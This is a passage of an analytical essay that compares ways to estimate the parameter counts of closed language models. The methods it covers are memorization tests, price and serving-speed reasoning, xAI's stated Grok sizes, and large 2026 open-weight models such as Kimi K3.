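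The factual-recall estimate for GPT-4.1 may be too high, because the model rarely declines to answer and the revised scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers. The famous-texts estimate may be too low, because post-training can make a model worse at continuing a passage word for word. There is no direct test of either explanation.

The Claude models show the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4's frequent refusals pulled its recall estimate down to 49 billion parameters, while the method based on famous texts gives a lower bound of 405 billion. A request for the next word of *Moby Dick* should be less likely to trigger a refusal than a question about an obscure researcher, so the famous texts are probably the better guide for models that refuse often.

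Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measure how much a model has memorized. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters. Li estimates it at 18 billion and suggests that frequent refusals lowered the estimate. But Nikolić's estimate is also low, at 37 billion, so Scout may have memorized less than its size would allow. If the two methods agree on a closed model's size, they could both be wrong for the same reason.

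### Price and serving speed

A model's size can also be estimated from what it costs to run. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so a larger model is slower or needs more chips. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Epoch AI, December 2024) used this relationship to estimate the sizes of two leading models.

Erdil based the estimates on public prices and speeds. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o best matched a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at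 60 tokens per second, and cost $15, which suggested about 400 billion parameters.

A simplified calculation shows how much a size estimate based on speed depends on the assumed precision. Eight H200s can together read about 38 trillion bytes per second. A dense model with 200 billion parameters takes up 200 billion bytes at 8 bits per weight, so the chips can read it about 190 times per second, which limits each user to about 190 tokens per second. At 16 bits the limit is 96. An outsider who doesn't know the precision could therefore be wrong about the size by a factor of two.

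Batching, or serving many users at once, has an even larger effect on cost because the chips read the weights only once per step for the whole batch. Eight H200s cost $24 an hour, so serving one user at 100 tokens per second costs $67 per million tokens. With 32 users at the same speed, the cost drops to about $2. In practice, larger batches slow each user down, which is why Erdil considered price and speed together. The developer's profit margin is still unknown, so a high price could mean a large model or a large markup.

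Erdil said the figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. The method also needs a known size to scale from, and the 1.8 trillion parameters it assumes for GPT-4 are a rumour. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* gives about 1 trillion for GPT-4 and notes that OpenAI has never confirmed it. Taking an eighth of that would give 125 billion for GPT-4o. The estimate of 200 billion lies between the other two methods' figures for GPT-4o, 139 and 390 billion, so this is one closed model on which the three methods roughly agree.

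Since 2024, very sparse models have weakened the link between speed and total size. Erdil reasoned that a model had to be much smaller than GPT-4 to be served comfortably at over 100 tokens per second. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running one of Alibaba's open models, reports 304 tokens per second per user, although the model has 2.4 trillion parameters. It runs on eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with 4-bit weights and a technique that drafts several tokens at a time. Only 95 billion parameters are active for each token, and at 4 bits they take up 48 billion bytes, a hundredth of what all 2.4 trillion would take up at 16 bits.

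Batching reduces that advantage because different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read more experts. Even so, price and speed are now better guides to the active parameter count than to the total. An analyst who applied the 2024 rule to this model would have guessed a size many times too small.

A technique published in July 2026 estimates a model's parameter count, depth and hidden dimension (the length of the list of numbers passed from layer to layer). In tests on 32 open models, the average error for the hidden dimension was 23%, or 9% for MoE models alone. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count came within 53%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 3.2-fold interval for factual recall, though it looks smaller, because it is an average error and the other is a 90% interval. Closed models may also run on quite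 different hardware from the open models tested.

### What xAI has said about Grok

Developers of closed models seldom reveal their sizes, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has done so several times. On 15 November 2025, he said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who maintains a large table of model sizes, quotes this as confirmation of the table's earlier estimates. The figure for Grok-4.20 below comes from press reports. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) described a new 1.5-trillion-parameter model as about three times the size of the model then in use, and MindStudio, a software company's blog, identified the smaller model as Grok 4.2.

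| Model | Stated size (trillions) | Thompson's estimate | Factual recall (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 (0.64–6.6) |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 (0.62–6.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | about 0.5 | – | 0.69 (0.22–2.2) |

Thompson's estimates predate the statement and match it exactly. They count as only one success, because Thompson's figure for Grok-4 followed from xAI's saying that the model was an upgrade of Grok-3 and not a new pre-training run. The estimates draw on many kinds of evidence, including prices, benchmark scores, chip supplies, rumours and private conversations with laboratories. Nobody else can repeat the procedure, and Thompson chose which cases to present.

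The factual-recall estimates were off by factors of 1.4 to 1.5. Li published them after Musk's statement, so they weren't forecasts, but the calibration didn't use the Grok models. Because the interval spans a factor of ten, a disclosed figure falling inside it is only weak evidence for the method. The change between models is more informative. xAI says Grok-4.20 has about a sixth as many parameters as Grok-4, and the recall estimate fell by a factor of three. A method that mainly tracked general capability would more likely have shown an increase, since Grok-4.20 is the newer model.

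These tests depend on the accuracy of the statements they use. Musk gave round numbers in an interview, and xAI hasn't released the models' weights, so outsiders can't count the parameters. Figures for planned models are even less reliable. MindStudio reported that xAI planned to release a 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok 4.5 in late May, while tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* reported in July that Grok 4.6 would have 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.7 2.1 trillion.

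Outside estimates can also stop agreeing when one of them is revised. In April 2026, Thompson counted Claude Opus 4.6 as a match because the table listed about 5 trillion parameters and the first version of the factual-recall test gave 5.3 trillion. After the test was audited, its estimate fell to 1.6 trillion. Thompson also cites Erdil's 200 billion as independent support for an estimate of OpenAI's o1, but Erdil's figure was for GPT-4o. An analyst who collects published sizes for a regression could easily count such figures as separate evidence and get a flattened or circular fit.

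### Open models above 1.6 trillion parameters

The largest calibration model has 1.6 trillion parameters for factual recall and 405 billion for the famous texts. At least three larger open-weight models came out in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the weights were released on 27 July. In August, Alibaba's Qwen team released the 2.4-trillion-parameter model mentioned above. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the third release in November.

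| Model | Total (trillions) | Active (billions) | Can it answer without reasoning first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | 104 | no |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 | 95 | only in the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 | about 104 | not stated |

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a circulating estimate put its active parameter count at 50 billion. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, and 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion total parameters is 50 billion. The true count is twice as high because every token also passes through the attention layers, two shared experts and other common parts.

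The two memory-based papers predate these models and don't cover them. Nikolić's test requires reasoning to be off, so it can't be run as designed on Kimi K3. It could be run on Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba describes as the official version of the open model, with added features such as image input.

For the factual-recall test, which allows reasoning, the published line predicts scores of about 79% for Kimi K3 and 78% for the Qwen model, give or take 8 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little as a separate data point for size because Moonshot built it by further post-training K3 (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro would show how far post-training alone can move the size estimate.

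Kimi K3's result would help check the size estimates for the largest closed models. If Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's score with only 2.8 trillion parameters, the line would overestimate its size by a factor of 1.7, and the estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 would probably be too high as well.
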